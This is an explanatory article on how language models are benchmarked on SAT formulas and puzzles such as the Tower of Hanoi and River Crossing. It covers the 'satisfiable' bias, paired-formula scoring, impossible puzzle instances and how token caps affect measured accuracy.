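The spacing of the densities also matters, though less. Hazra and colleagues sampled ten-variable formulas at intervals of 0.1 between densities 1 and 6, then smoothed the curves. Zhang and colleagues tested no densities between 4.0 and 4.5, so they could have underestimated a narrow dip in the accuracy of a model that otherwise did well.

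### Where accuracy falls now

By early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a density sweep of random 3-SAT on the year's leading models. GPT-5, from 2025, is the strongest model with a published sweep. Its results suggest that the number of variables now matters more than the distance from the threshold. On matched pairs of formulas with densities of about 3.5 to 4, below the threshold, GPT-5 was nearly perfect with ten variables, but with 25 it judged both formulas correctly in only 79% of pairs.

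The newest results on random formulas are Verma's, from July 2026, though he used older models and only two densities. Each model judged 60 satisfiable formulas at a density of about 3 and 60 unsatisfiable ones at about 6:

| Model | Satisfiable, density 3 | Unsatisfiable, density 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 92% | 27% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 38% | 2% |
| Always "satisfiable" | 100% | 0% |
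| Guessing from density | 100% | 100% |

Llama 4 is indistinguishable from the guesser that always answers "satisfiable". Mistral Large 3 scored much worse on the satisfiable formulas, largely because it gave no verdict on 58% of them and Verma counted those as errors. It answered about nine in ten of the rest correctly.

Sun and Meel wrote in *SAT-RL* (October 2026) that accuracy still drops significantly as the number of constraints and the search space grow. But the benchmarks they cite are from 2025, so the latest models may perform differently. A new sweep would need to start well above ten variables, because GPT-5 already made few mistakes at ten.

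### Thresholds in problems and collapses in accuracy

The satisfiability threshold is a property of the formulas. A solver can locate it without a language model, and it doesn't move as models improve. Several papers from 2026 instead use "phase transition" for a sudden drop in a model's accuracy as tasks become larger or more complicated. That drop can occur at different points for different models, and it can occur even if every problem has a solution.

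*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured such a drop. The prompts asked for a short text that obeyed between one and twelve instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and a program checked each instruction. Across 15 models, the average success rate on a single instruction declined slowly, following 72% × 0.922^(k−1) for k instructions. The chance of obeying all of them fell much faster, and with eight instructions, models obeyed each one about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, fell below a 50% chance of obeying every instruction when given seven, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

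Vasileva found that failures on different instructions were nearly independent, so a given model's success rates on a set of instructions roughly multiply. Multiplying the pooled average doesn't work, since 0.41 to the eighth power is less than 0.1%. Most of the complete successes must have come from the stronger models and the easier instructions.

This benchmark also contains something like a satisfiability threshold, which Vasileva deliberately removed. Some instructions contradict each other, so a program rejected combinations containing contradictions before any model saw them. It rejected about 32% of the combinations with four instructions and 98% of those with twelve. The rising rejection rate reflects a change in the problems, but accuracy collapsed on the remaining combinations, all of which could be satisfied.

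Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar collapse in *Logical Phase Transitions*. As logical depth increases, accuracy stays stable up to a critical depth and then falls abruptly, a change they compare to water freezing.

An abrupt fall in accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model has switched from reasoning to guessing. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) define "reasoning collapse" as a sharp fall in success and locate it at the steepest point of the accuracy curve. They tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, including SAT, and often saw accuracy fall by more than 50% once the puzzles passed some level of complexity. They expected genuine reasoning to degrade gradually and pattern matching to fail suddenly.

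Their own formula for accumulating errors supports the opposite conclusion. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes L steps with probability p^L. The Tower of Hanoi, another of the nine puzzles, needs 2^n − 1 moves for n disks. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time would solve it 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven and 8% with eight. Its accuracy appears to collapse even though its method and its reliability per move stay the same. Every falling curve also has a steepest point, so finding one doesn't establish that anything special happens there.

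In random 3-SAT with a fixed number of variables, raising the density also makes the problem longer, so accuracy may fall simply because there are more clauses to handle. A builder can separate the effects of density and length by keeping the number of clauses constant and changing the number of variables. Ninety-two clauses give a density of about 3.1 with 30 variables, 4.6 with 20 and 6.1 with 15. If a model that has to supply witnesses does worse at 20 variables than at 30, the length of the clause list can't be the reason.

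## What goes wrong when a problem has no solution?

A model can prove that a formula with 20 variables is satisfiable by writing down 20 values. To prove that one is unsatisfiable, it has to rule out all 1,048,576 assignments. One contradiction can eliminate a whole branch of them, but the argument may still be long. Take the unsatisfiable formula with nine clauses on A, B, C and D. A proof by resolution has eight steps:

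1. ¬A ∨ B, from ¬A ∨ B ∨ D and ¬A ∨ B ∨ ¬D
2. ¬A ∨ ¬B, from ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C and ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬C
3. ¬A, from steps 1 and 2
4. A ∨ B, from A ∨ B ∨ C and A ∨ B ∨ ¬C
5. A ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬D, from A ∨ ¬B ∨ C and A ∨ ¬C ∨ ¬D
6. A ∨ ¬B, from step 5 and A ∨ ¬B ∨ D
7. A, from steps 4 and 6
8. A contradiction, from steps 3 and 7

Test builders rarely ask for a proof that a problem has no solution. Many tests give credit for "satisfiable" only if the model supplies a valid solution, but give full marks for answering "unsatisfiable" without any justification. The model gets the same score whether it found a proof, guessed, or gave up searching.

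A wrong "satisfiable" is also easier to catch than a wrong "unsatisfiable". If a model calls an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable and supplies an assignment, a program can check the assignment and will find at least one clause that fails. A wrong "unsatisfiable" goes unnoticed unless someone else finds an assignment that satisfies the formula.

### The bias towards "satisfiable"

Many models tend to answer "satisfiable", even when a contradiction is easy to prove. Es-sebbani and colleagues built unsatisfiable 2-SAT formulas around loops of implications. Following the loop is a complete proof, which takes at most five steps in a five-clause formula. Llama 3.3 judged none of the five-clause formulas correctly, and at most 20% at any size up to 100 clauses. Qwen3-Next judged all of the five-clause formulas correctly and 77% of those with 100 clauses. Two Phi reasoning models scored 83% and 95%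 at five clauses, and both scored zero at 100.

Wei and colleagues found the same weakness in story puzzles. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model they tested, was right on 89.4% of all puzzles but only 65.0% of the hard unsatisfiable ones, where guessing would give 50%. They attribute the difficulty to the need to search the whole space of solutions, but that can't be the full explanation, because their puzzles average 35.8 variables and only 20.6 clauses. A minimal set of contradictory clauses always has more clauses than variables, so in a puzzle of average size the contradiction involves at most about 20 of the 36 variables. The model only has to find the few clauses that clash.

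### Pairs that differ by one edit

After their density sweep, Zhang and colleagues tested for this bias. They generated random 3-SAT formulas at densities from 3.5 to 4.0 and kept only the unsatisfiable ones, collecting 70 at each of 13 sizes from 5 to 140 variables. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew, with sharp drops from 25 variables upwards. The reasoning models did better than the others, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku failed almost completely on the larger formulas.

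A model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would score 100% on this set of unsatisfiable formulas. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired every formula with a satisfiable one. Their program flipped one literal in a randomly chosen clause. If the formula was still unsatisfiable, the program tried replacing a literal with another variable, and then deleting a clause. The two formulas have the same variables and almost the same density, so a model can't tell them apart by length.

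They scored the models by the Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR), the share of pairs in which a model judges both formulas correctly. Let r_S be its accuracy on the satisfiable formulas and r_U its accuracy on the unsatisfiable ones. The ADR can't exceed either of these. A pair fails only if at least one judgment in it is wrong, so the share of failed pairs is at most (1 − r_S) + (1 − r_U). This gives

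max(0, r_S + r_U − 1) ≤ ADR ≤ min(r_S, r_U).

If a model is right on 90% of the satisfiable formulas and 70% of the unsatisfiable ones, its accuracy is 80% and its ADR is between 0.6 and 0.7. If its errors on the two members of a pair are independent, the ADR is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

A model that gives the same answer to every formula has an ADR of zero. So does one that guesses from density, unless its cutoff falls between the two partners, which is rare. Coin-flipping scores 0.25. A biased guesser that answers "satisfiable" with probability p scores p(1 − p), which is 0.20 when p is 72% and 0.09 when p is 90%. Zhang and colleagues treat an ADR below 0.2, which was typical of non-reasoning models on formulas with 25 or more variables, as a collapse of reasoning. But differences below 0.25 may reflect only how biased a model's guessing is.

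Ordinary accuracy is easier to interpret here because every guesser scores 50% on balanced pairs, whatever its bias. Every model except GPT-5 scored around 50% on formulas with 25 or more variables, so most showed little or no ability to tell the formulas apart.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on graph-colouring problems of size 30. GPT-5's accuracy was 0.77 and its ADR was 0.60, which they take as a sign that the usual metrics overstate its reasoning. Their precision and recall figures imply accuracies of about 0.76 and 0.79 on the two kinds of problem. Their product is 0.60, so the ADR added no information beyond the two separate accuracies.

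On the 3-SAT pairs, GPT-5's ADR was 0.79 with 25 variables and 0.35 with 50. The second figure is very uncertain, and the researchers left it off their graph, because only about 20% of the runs finished before the time limit. It must be a share of the finished runs, since GPT-5 couldn't have got both formulas right in 35% of all pairs after finishing only a fifth of the runs. Counting unfinished runs as failures would lower it to 0.07 or less. A fifth of 70 pairs is 14, and random guessing would get both formulas right in five or more of those about a quarter of the time. GPT-5 clearly got worse between 25 and 50 variables, but these results don't show whether it still did better than chance at 50.

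GPT-5 remained strong on 2-SAT pairs with 50 variables, so a general bias against answering "unsatisfiable" cannot alone explain its errors on other problems. Zhang and colleagues also translated the 25-variable 3-SAT pairs into vertex cover problems, where the task is to pick a limited number of points in a network so that every line touches at least one of them. GPT-5's ADR dropped from 0.79 to about 0.27, barely above coin-flipping. The longer text may account for much of the drop, because the usual translation turns a formula with 25 variables and 94 clauses into a network of 332 points.

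### Are the paired formulas typical?

Unsatisfiable formulas are uncommon at densities from 3.5 to 4.0, especially among large formulas. Based on the slopes Crawford and Auton measured, roughly one formula in 20 is unsatisfiable at 140 variables and a density of 4.0, and far fewer than one in a thousand at 3.5. Unsatisfiable formulas collected at these densities may have longer or shorter proofs than those near the threshold. With fewer clauses, a search usually has to follow each branch further before it meets a contradiction, which lengthens the proof. But some of these formulas may be unsatisfiable only because a few clauses contradict each other, and a model that notices those clauses has a short proof. A builder can find out which effect matters more by measuring each formula's conflict count and the size of its smallest contradictory subset.

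A model that relies on density will also miss the unsatisfiable formulas at 3.5, because large formulas at that density are usually satisfiable. This may explain some of GPT-5's errors. It doesn't explain why most other models missed unsatisfiable formulas, because in the density sweep they also answered "satisfiable" at 5.0 and 5.5, where large formulas are usually unsatisfiable.

The satisfiable partners are unusual as well. Suppose the program made a formula satisfiable by editing clause C. Any witness for the new formula satisfies all the other original clauses, so it must violate the original C, because the original formula was unsatisfiable. All three literals of the original C are therefore false in every witness, so at least three variables are frozen. Ordinary random formulas with 25 variables and 94 clauses have about 119 witnesses on average, but a partner made in this way may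 have only a handful. GPT-5 scored 0.79 on these unusual formulas, and its score on random ones could be quite different.

### Looking for a witness that doesn't exist

Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, examined what models write when they wrongly call a formula satisfiable. They tested five open models at several levels of difficulty and counted truncated or unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. Llama3-70B scored 52.6% on satisfiable formulas and 15.9% on unsatisfiable ones at the difficulty levels where it solved some but not all of the satisfiable formulas. On the unsatisfiable formulas, 80.0% of its completed answers claimed that a solution existed. Llama3-8B and OLMo2-13B often made the same mistake, while the two Qwen3 models solved nearly all the unsatisfiable formulas.

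A program sorted the sentences of each answer by function, such as checking a clause or looking for a contradiction. In the wrong answers, the models spent more of their working testing candidate assignments and less deriving contradictions. Sourav and Balwani conclude that these models were searching for a satisfying assignment when they needed to prove that none existed.

They then reran Llama3-70B on the same unsatisfiable formulas with two different prompts. In one, they told the model the previous answer might be incorrect and asked for another careful attempt. In the other, they told it to split the problem into cases, work out the consequences of each and look for contradictions.

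| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong "satisfiable" answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.3% | |
| Try again | 10.0% | 6 of 52 |
| Search for a proof | 85.0% | 44 of 52 |

This is a large effect, but the second prompt also hints at the answer. It says that the formula may be unsatisfiable and tells the model to try to prove it. Every formula in the experiment was unsatisfiable, so a model that merely took the hint would also have improved. Sourav and Balwani found more contradiction-seeking sentences in the new answers, but the prompt had asked for them, and nobody checked whether the arguments were valid proofs. Giving Llama3-70B the same prompt with satisfiable formulas it had originally solved would settle whether it was merely taking the hint. If it now called many of those formulas unsatisfiable, the prompt would have replaced one bias with another.

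### The River Crossing dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed study, scored models on some puzzles that had no solution. It tested reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI on four kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, and reported that accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain complexity. In River Crossing, several actors, each with an agent, have to cross a river in a small boat that can't travel empty. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. A program simulated each proposed list of moves and gave credit only if everyone crossed safely.

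The boat held two people for puzzles with two or three pairs and three people for larger ones. With a three-person boat, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs. Whenever both banks have agents, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. To finish, the boat must at some point take all the agents still on the starting bank across together. With six pairs, this requires at least three pairs to be on the far bank already while the boat is at the starting bank. If the far bank has no agents, a crossing can bring at most three, so it then holds at most three complete pairs. If it already has one or two pairs, a crossing can add only one more, because the boat has no room for two. In both cases, the far bank has at most three pairs when someone has to row back. The rowers must include either a complete pair or all the agents on that bank, because any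 other choice leaves an actor with the wrong agent. At most two complete pairs remain, so the far bank never has three pairs while the boat is at the starting bank.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, pointed out the error within days. Lawsen argued that models had received zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems". The puzzles with six or more pairs were invalid as tests of whether a model can find a solution, but the comment includes no River Crossing answers in which a model recognised that the puzzle was unsolvable. A model that proposed illegal moves and one that explained why the crossing was impossible would both have scored zero, so it is impossible to tell from the scores which happened.

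In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They wrote that larger puzzles need a boat for four, which changes the structure of the problem, but did not say outright that the original versions had no solution. They argued that their conclusion stands, because performance mostly collapsed at three pairs, where the puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. This reply is fair, since models did fail a solvable puzzle, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first illegal move around the fourth move. However, the four remaining puzzle sizes are too few to trace how accuracy changes with complexity.

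Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with only solvable puzzles. A puzzle with a boat that holds k people is solvable if k is at least four or if there are at most 2k − 1 pairs. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each combination of pairs and boat size. It reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four, and struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

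Success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a model only has to find one pattern and repeat it. With a boat for four, two pairs cross and one pair rows back until everyone is over, which takes 197 moves. The retest also used a different model, so it can't show that the failures at three pairs in the original study were artefacts.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare the difficulty at five pairs to a phase transition, since five is the most pairs that can cross in a boat for three. The comparison is loose, because three pairs is the limit for a boat for two, and Gemini found that puzzle easy. The retest left out the impossible puzzles, so it doesn't settle Lawsen's claim that models had recognised them as impossible.

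### Ways to score unsolvable problems

The table shows what four simple strategies would earn under six scoring rules. Half the formulas in the test are unsatisfiable, except in the fifth row, where all are satisfiable. The first three strategies never supply a valid witness. The fourth is a model that finds a witness for 60% of the satisfiable formulas and otherwise answers "unsatisfiable" without proof.

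| Needed for credit | Always "satisfiable" | Always "unsatisfiable" | Coin-flipping | Search, then give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Correct verdicts on both members of a pair | 0% | 0% | 25% | 60% |
| Witness, or a correct "unsatisfiable" | 0% | 50% | 25% | 80% |
| The same, for both members of a pair | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Witness, satisfiable formulas only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
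| Witness, or a checked proof | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The simplest remedy is to use only solvable problems. This would have prevented the River Crossing error, and it makes every answer easy to check. But such a test can't show whether a model notices that a task is impossible, which matters when someone asks a model to draw up a timetable from conflicting requirements.

Pairing each satisfiable formula with an unsatisfiable one makes guessing ineffective, especially when the model must give a witness for the satisfiable formula. But pairing doesn't distinguish a model that proves unsatisfiability from one that gives up, because giving up is always the right response to the unsatisfiable formula. A model that found witnesses for 60% of the satisfiable formulas and proved every unsatisfiable one would also get the 60% score shown in the fourth row.

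An explicit "no solution" option, which the River Crossing prompt did not offer, lets a model report that a puzzle is impossible but doesn't ensure that it will detect this. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) describes a training method meant to help models detect unsolvable problems. On ZebraLogic puzzles, it raised the share of unsolvable ones detected from 36.0% to 47.3%, still less than half. A detection rate also means little without the rate at which the model rejects solvable puzzles, since answering "no solution" more often can raise both. A builder can discourage this by offering "I could not find one" as a separate answer worth zero and subtracting a mark for every wrong "no solution". If half the problems are solvable, blindly guessing "no solution" then gains nothing on average.

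Requiring a proof is the only rule in the table that penalises giving up. Wei and colleagues came closer to this rule by asking models to explain their verdicts. They then used a second language model, GPT-4o, to compare each explanation of unsatisfiability with a minimal set of contradictory clauses. Explanations were less reliable for satisfiable puzzles than for unsatisfiable ones. The bias towards "satisfiable" may be the reason. The researchers graded explanations only when the verdict was right, and a model that answers "satisfiable" by default will often be right without having found a witness.

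Formal proofs remove the need for a judge. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) introduces ProofGrid, a benchmark in which models write and repair proofs in a logical language simple enough to explain in a short prompt. A program checks each proof, overlooks minor notation slips and identifies the first substantive error. On one proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%. On a harder one, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%. Models also often wrote steps that they rejected as invalid when shown them in isolation, which is a good reason not to accept a plausible explanation as proof.

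ProofGrid leaves out satisfiability problems because a model could hand them to a solver. A benchmark builder who bans solvers could still ask for similar proofs of unsatisfiability, either as resolution steps or as a list of cases that each end in a violated clause. The main obstacle is length, since a model could run out of space before finishing a correct proof. Judging by the number of calls Sheshadri's DPLL solver made near the threshold, a proof by cases might take a few dozen lines with 20 variables and several hundred with 50.

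## When does a low score reflect output limits and not reasoning?

A model that runs out of tokens before it answers usually scores zero, just as if it had answered wrongly. Testers cap how much a model may write, and truncation is when this cap or a time limit cuts an answer off.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the output cap from 256 to 512 tokens reduced the share of one model's answers that were cut off from 59.2% to 3.0%, and accuracy rose from 51.55% to 92.04%. Doubling the cap again added only 1.14 points. Only 40.8% of the answers finished within 256 tokens, so more than a tenth of all answers must have included the right result before they were cut off.

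### Problem, working and answer

A problem, its working and its final answer can differ greatly in length. A 3-SAT formula with 20 variables and 92 clauses contains 276 literals. The answer is either a satisfying assignment of 20 values or the single word "unsatisfiable". The working may take a few lines or many pages, depending on how much the model has to search.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of N disks has to move from one peg to another using a third. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. The simple method is to move the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, then move the other disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks take 2^N − 1 moves. The problem fits in a few sentences at any size, but the answer has 255 moves for eight disks and 32,767 for 15.

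A token cap limits how much a model can search in a 3-SAT test, while in the Tower of Hanoi it limits the length of the move list the model can write.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models up to 64,000 tokens and analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size. The grading program accepted any legal sequence of moves that reached the goal, even if it was not the shortest. With extended thinking, Claude was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the algorithm in the prompt did not help.

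Lawsen objected that the models were hitting output limits. At ten tokens per move, a solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so no model could have listed the moves for 13 disks within the cap. But the models' performance collapsed with far fewer disks. The full solution for eight disks would have fit within the cap 25 times. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that models repeat the full list of moves at every step, but commenters pointed out that they don't.

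Lawsen now argues that models choose to stop early. Someone who repeated the experiment had posted answers in which a model said it would stop to avoid making the list too long. A grader should not count such an answer as a failed attempt to find the moves. But a few examples don't show how common this was.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. The models were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas listing every move would have taken about 328,000. Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The test also doesn't show whether a model can carry out the program's steps reliably, since the program is a textbook example that the model may already know.

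In their reply, Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed to where the first mistake occurred. With eight disks it came at around move 40, and with ten disks usually within the first 100 moves. A list of 100 moves takes about 1,000 tokens, so the output cap can't explain these mistakes. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a retest of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, in which no answer hit the 30,000-token cap.

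Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested more directly whether output limits explain failures on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request continuing from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving disks back and forth legally without progress.

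Output limits therefore do not explain the collapse at eight disks. But the retest doesn't show that the model lacked the method either, because it still had to produce hundreds of legal moves across the batches, and a single error could ruin the result.

### How small errors add up

Lawsen applies the formula for accumulating errors to single tokens. If p is the chance of getting one token right, the chance of writing T tokens without a mistake is p^T. A ten-disk solution takes about 10,000 tokens. A model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time would write the whole solution without a mistake 37% of the time, and at 99.9% per token it would do so less than 0.005% of the time.

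The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. But a model can notice a mistake in its working and go back. Even in the final list, a legal but unhelpful move does not by itself make the answer fail here, because the grader accepted longer solutions. Lawsen presents the calculation as a flawed argument, arguing that models recognise their own limits and adapt. However, a model that notices its answer will be long may still miss an illegal move.

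Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out accumulated random slips by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token. The model still collapsed at eight disks. With ordinary random sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. This shows that random sampling did not cause the collapse, but the most probable token can also be wrong. If errors are independent, solving 18.2% corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, the model would solve 43% of seven-disk puzzles and 3% of nine-disk puzzles, so a steady error rate could explain this collapse.

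A constant error rate doesn't fit all the evidence, though. Claude got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both.

The formula can also hide a failure to learn the method. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) use it in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* to explain why the small models they trained solved only the one-disk puzzle. But the two-disk puzzle takes only three moves, so a small error rate per move would rarely cause a failure.

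### A token budget for 3-SAT

In 3-SAT, we can estimate when the working outgrows the cap. The physicists Cocco and Monasson, in *Analysis of the computational complexity of solving random satisfiability problems*, ran a simple DPLL program that always sets a variable from one of the shortest remaining clauses. With their correction for small formulas, the typical number of branching decisions for an unsatisfiable formula with n variables at a density of 4.3 is about

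0.67 · √n · 2^(0.089n).

This is a rough guide. For 120 variables it gives about 12,000 decisions, while an example in Cocco and Monasson's *Heuristic average-case analysis of the backtrack resolution of random 3-Satisfiability instances* took 7,597.

Suppose a language model carries out the same search in writing and never makes a mistake. For each decision it has to name a variable, try both values and write down what follows. If this takes 100 tokens, a cap of 16,000 tokens allows 160 decisions, which is enough for a typical formula with 56 variables. The table gives the largest number of variables for three caps and three assumptions about the length of a step:

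| Token cap | 20 tokens per decision | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 79 | 56 | 34 |
| 32,000 | 89 | 66 | 43 |
| 128,000 | 110 | 86 | 62 |

Doubling the output cap lets the model handle only about ten more variables, because the search grows exponentially. The length of the search also depends on how well the model chooses its variables. Sheshadri's plain DPLL needed 533 recursive calls at 50 variables, where the formula gives about 100 decisions. At 100 tokens per call, that is more than 53,000 tokens. The program that Crawford and Auton used averaged only 15 branching decisions at 75 variables, where the formula gives about 590. But it tries out several variables before each decision, and a model would have to write those trials down as well.

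Suppose each decision takes 100 tokens and about two thirds of formulas need a search within a factor of 1.5 of the typical size, which is roughly the spread that Crawford and Auton measured at 75 variables. If unfinished answers count as wrong, our flawless model with a cap of 16,000 tokens solves about 96% of unsatisfiable formulas with 46 variables, half of those with 56 and 4% of those with 66. With a cap of 128,000 tokens, it solves practically all of those with 66 variables. A plot of accuracy against size would show a collapse under either cap, but at different sizes, even though the model's reasoning is the same.

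The same limit can produce a dip in scores near the satisfiability threshold. At 75 variables, Cocco and Monasson's fits give about 590 decisions at a density of 4.3 but only about 50 at a density of 7. If each decision takes 100 tokens at both densities, that is 59,000 tokens and 5,000 tokens. With a 16,000-token cap, even a model that searches correctly would fail on most unsatisfiable formulas near the threshold and do well far above it.

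The estimate covers only unsatisfiable formulas. The search can end early on satisfiable ones, so accuracy would fall less steeply. Time limits have the same effect as token caps, and most of GPT-5's runs on 50-variable pairs timed out.

### When an easy formula uses up the budget

An answer can be truncated even when the token cap was large enough for the problem. Verma capped Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model from Nvidia, at 16,384 tokens and recorded how many it used. The model gave a verdict on 28 of the random unsatisfiable formulas with a density of about 6. All 28 answers reached the cap, and only about one in 28 was right. The model was always right on satisfiable formulas with a density of about 3.

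Those unsatisfiable formulas are easy for solvers. At 24 variables, the solver Glucose hit a median of 11 contradictions before it finished. If each contradiction took 100 tokens to write out, a search of that size would take about 1,100 tokens. The model had about 15 times that many and still didn't finish promptly, so its method was at least part of the problem. A higher token cap might have raised its score, but it would not have made the search efficient.

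Verma also compared two families of unsatisfiable formulas with nearly the same density, one of which takes solvers far more work. With the 16,384-token cap, the model used a median of 8,385 tokens on the harder family and 9,998 on the easier one. In a follow-up with a 32,768-token cap, the order reversed, with 19,976 on the harder family and 17,889 on the easier one, but that difference could well be chance. The follow-up used new and larger formulas, so we can't tell from it whether the 28 answers that hit the original cap would have been correct with a higher one.

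These token counts have several weaknesses as a measure of effort:

- They include the final answer, and they don't reveal how much computation went on inside the model.
- An answer that reaches the cap shows only that the model would have used at least that many tokens. In the follow-up, the correlation between tokens and solver conflicts on the random unsatisfiable formulas was −0.51 if Verma counted capped answers at the cap, and −0.02 if he left them out.
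- The provider's own truncation flag was useless at the lower cap. It marked none of 171 answers, while Verma's rule, which counts any answer that uses at least 95% of the cap, marked 45.
- Only one reasoning model gave enough usable answers. Another, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, gave no verdict on 72.8% of the formulas.

Verma doesn't conclude that the model wasted its tokens. To show that, he would have had to run the same formulas with different amounts of effort and compare the results.

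### How to report unfinished answers

Benchmark builders treat unfinished answers in different ways. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) excludes answers that exceed a length limit from its accuracy figure and reports them separately. *Seeking in Space* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, scores truncated and timed-out answers as unanswered, and drops a result from its ranking if they make up more than 15% of the responses.

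Excluding unfinished answers can overstate the ability of a model that finishes only the easy problems, though it seems fairer to the model than counting them as wrong. It can also leave nothing to score. In one condition of *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, all 20 of one model's trials exceeded the output limit. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 problems right and 25 wrong, and the limit cuts off the other 35. Its accuracy is 40% if unfinished answers count as wrong and 62% if they are excluded. If it had finished every answer, it could have scored anywhere from 40% to 75%. Publishing all three counts lets readers calculate these figures.

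A report should also separate the reasons for a missing answer:

- **Truncated:** the model reached the token cap.
- **Timed out:** the run reached a time limit, which may depend on how busy the provider's servers were.
- **Declined:** the model stopped by choice, for example because the list of moves would be too long.
- **Stopped early:** the model ended its output without finishing or explaining why. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found a case in which 55.1% of a retrained model's answers broke off before the reasoning was complete, but only 0.4% had reached the cap. More tokens would not have helped the rest.
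- **No response:** the request failed. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) keeps such failures apart from answers that used up their budget.

The best check is to plot accuracy against the token cap. If accuracy is still rising at the highest cap, the score partly reflects the budget. If it has levelled off and few answers are truncated, the remaining errors have another cause. The cap can also change how models rank. *Broken Chains* (2026) tested four models on competition mathematics problems with reduced token budgets. With 10% of the usual tokens, the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek solved none of the problems, while Grok solved 83%. Gemini solved 67% when it wrote no reasoning, but only 17% when the cap cut its reasoning short.

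One long run per problem is often enough to plot scores against token caps. The tester records how many tokens the model had used when it answered, then counts the answer as missing at every lower cap. This works only if the model doesn't adjust its reasoning to the cap. If the model is told its cap, each cap needs a separate run.

For puzzles with very long answers, the tester can also ask for only part of the answer. Asking for the next ten moves from a random position in a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi tests whether the model can apply the method, without requiring it to write out all 4,095 moves.

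## Does difficulty for a solver predict difficulty for a language model?

Builders of threshold-based tests assume that formulas requiring more work from a solver also lead a language model to make more errors. This is reasonable if the model searches roughly as a solver does, because each contradiction it has to work through is another chance to make a mistake. A model that handled each contradiction correctly 99.5% of the time would make no errors on 85% of formulas with 33 contradictions, but on only 57% of those with 113.

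Varying the density of random formulas can't show whether difficulty for a solver predicts difficulty for a language model, because solver effort changes along with density and the model may be responding to density alone. Comparing random formulas of equal size and density would avoid this problem, but solver effort varies too little among them. A good test needs formulas that look alike but differ greatly in solver effort.

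### Parity formulas on graphs

Tseitin formulas, which the logician G. S. Tseitin introduced in the 1960s, come close to this. Each formula is based on a graph, with a true/false variable for each edge and a charge of 0 or 1 for each vertex. The number of true edges at a vertex must be odd if its charge is 1 and even if its charge is 0.

Take a triangle with edges A, B and C, and give every corner a charge of 1. Two edges meet at each corner, so exactly one of them must be true. As clauses, the three corners become:

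- A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ ¬B
- B ∨ C and ¬B ∨ ¬C
- A ∨ C and ¬A ∨ ¬C

If A is true, then B and C must both be false, which violates B ∨ C. If A is false, B and C must both be true, which violates ¬B ∨ ¬C. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable.

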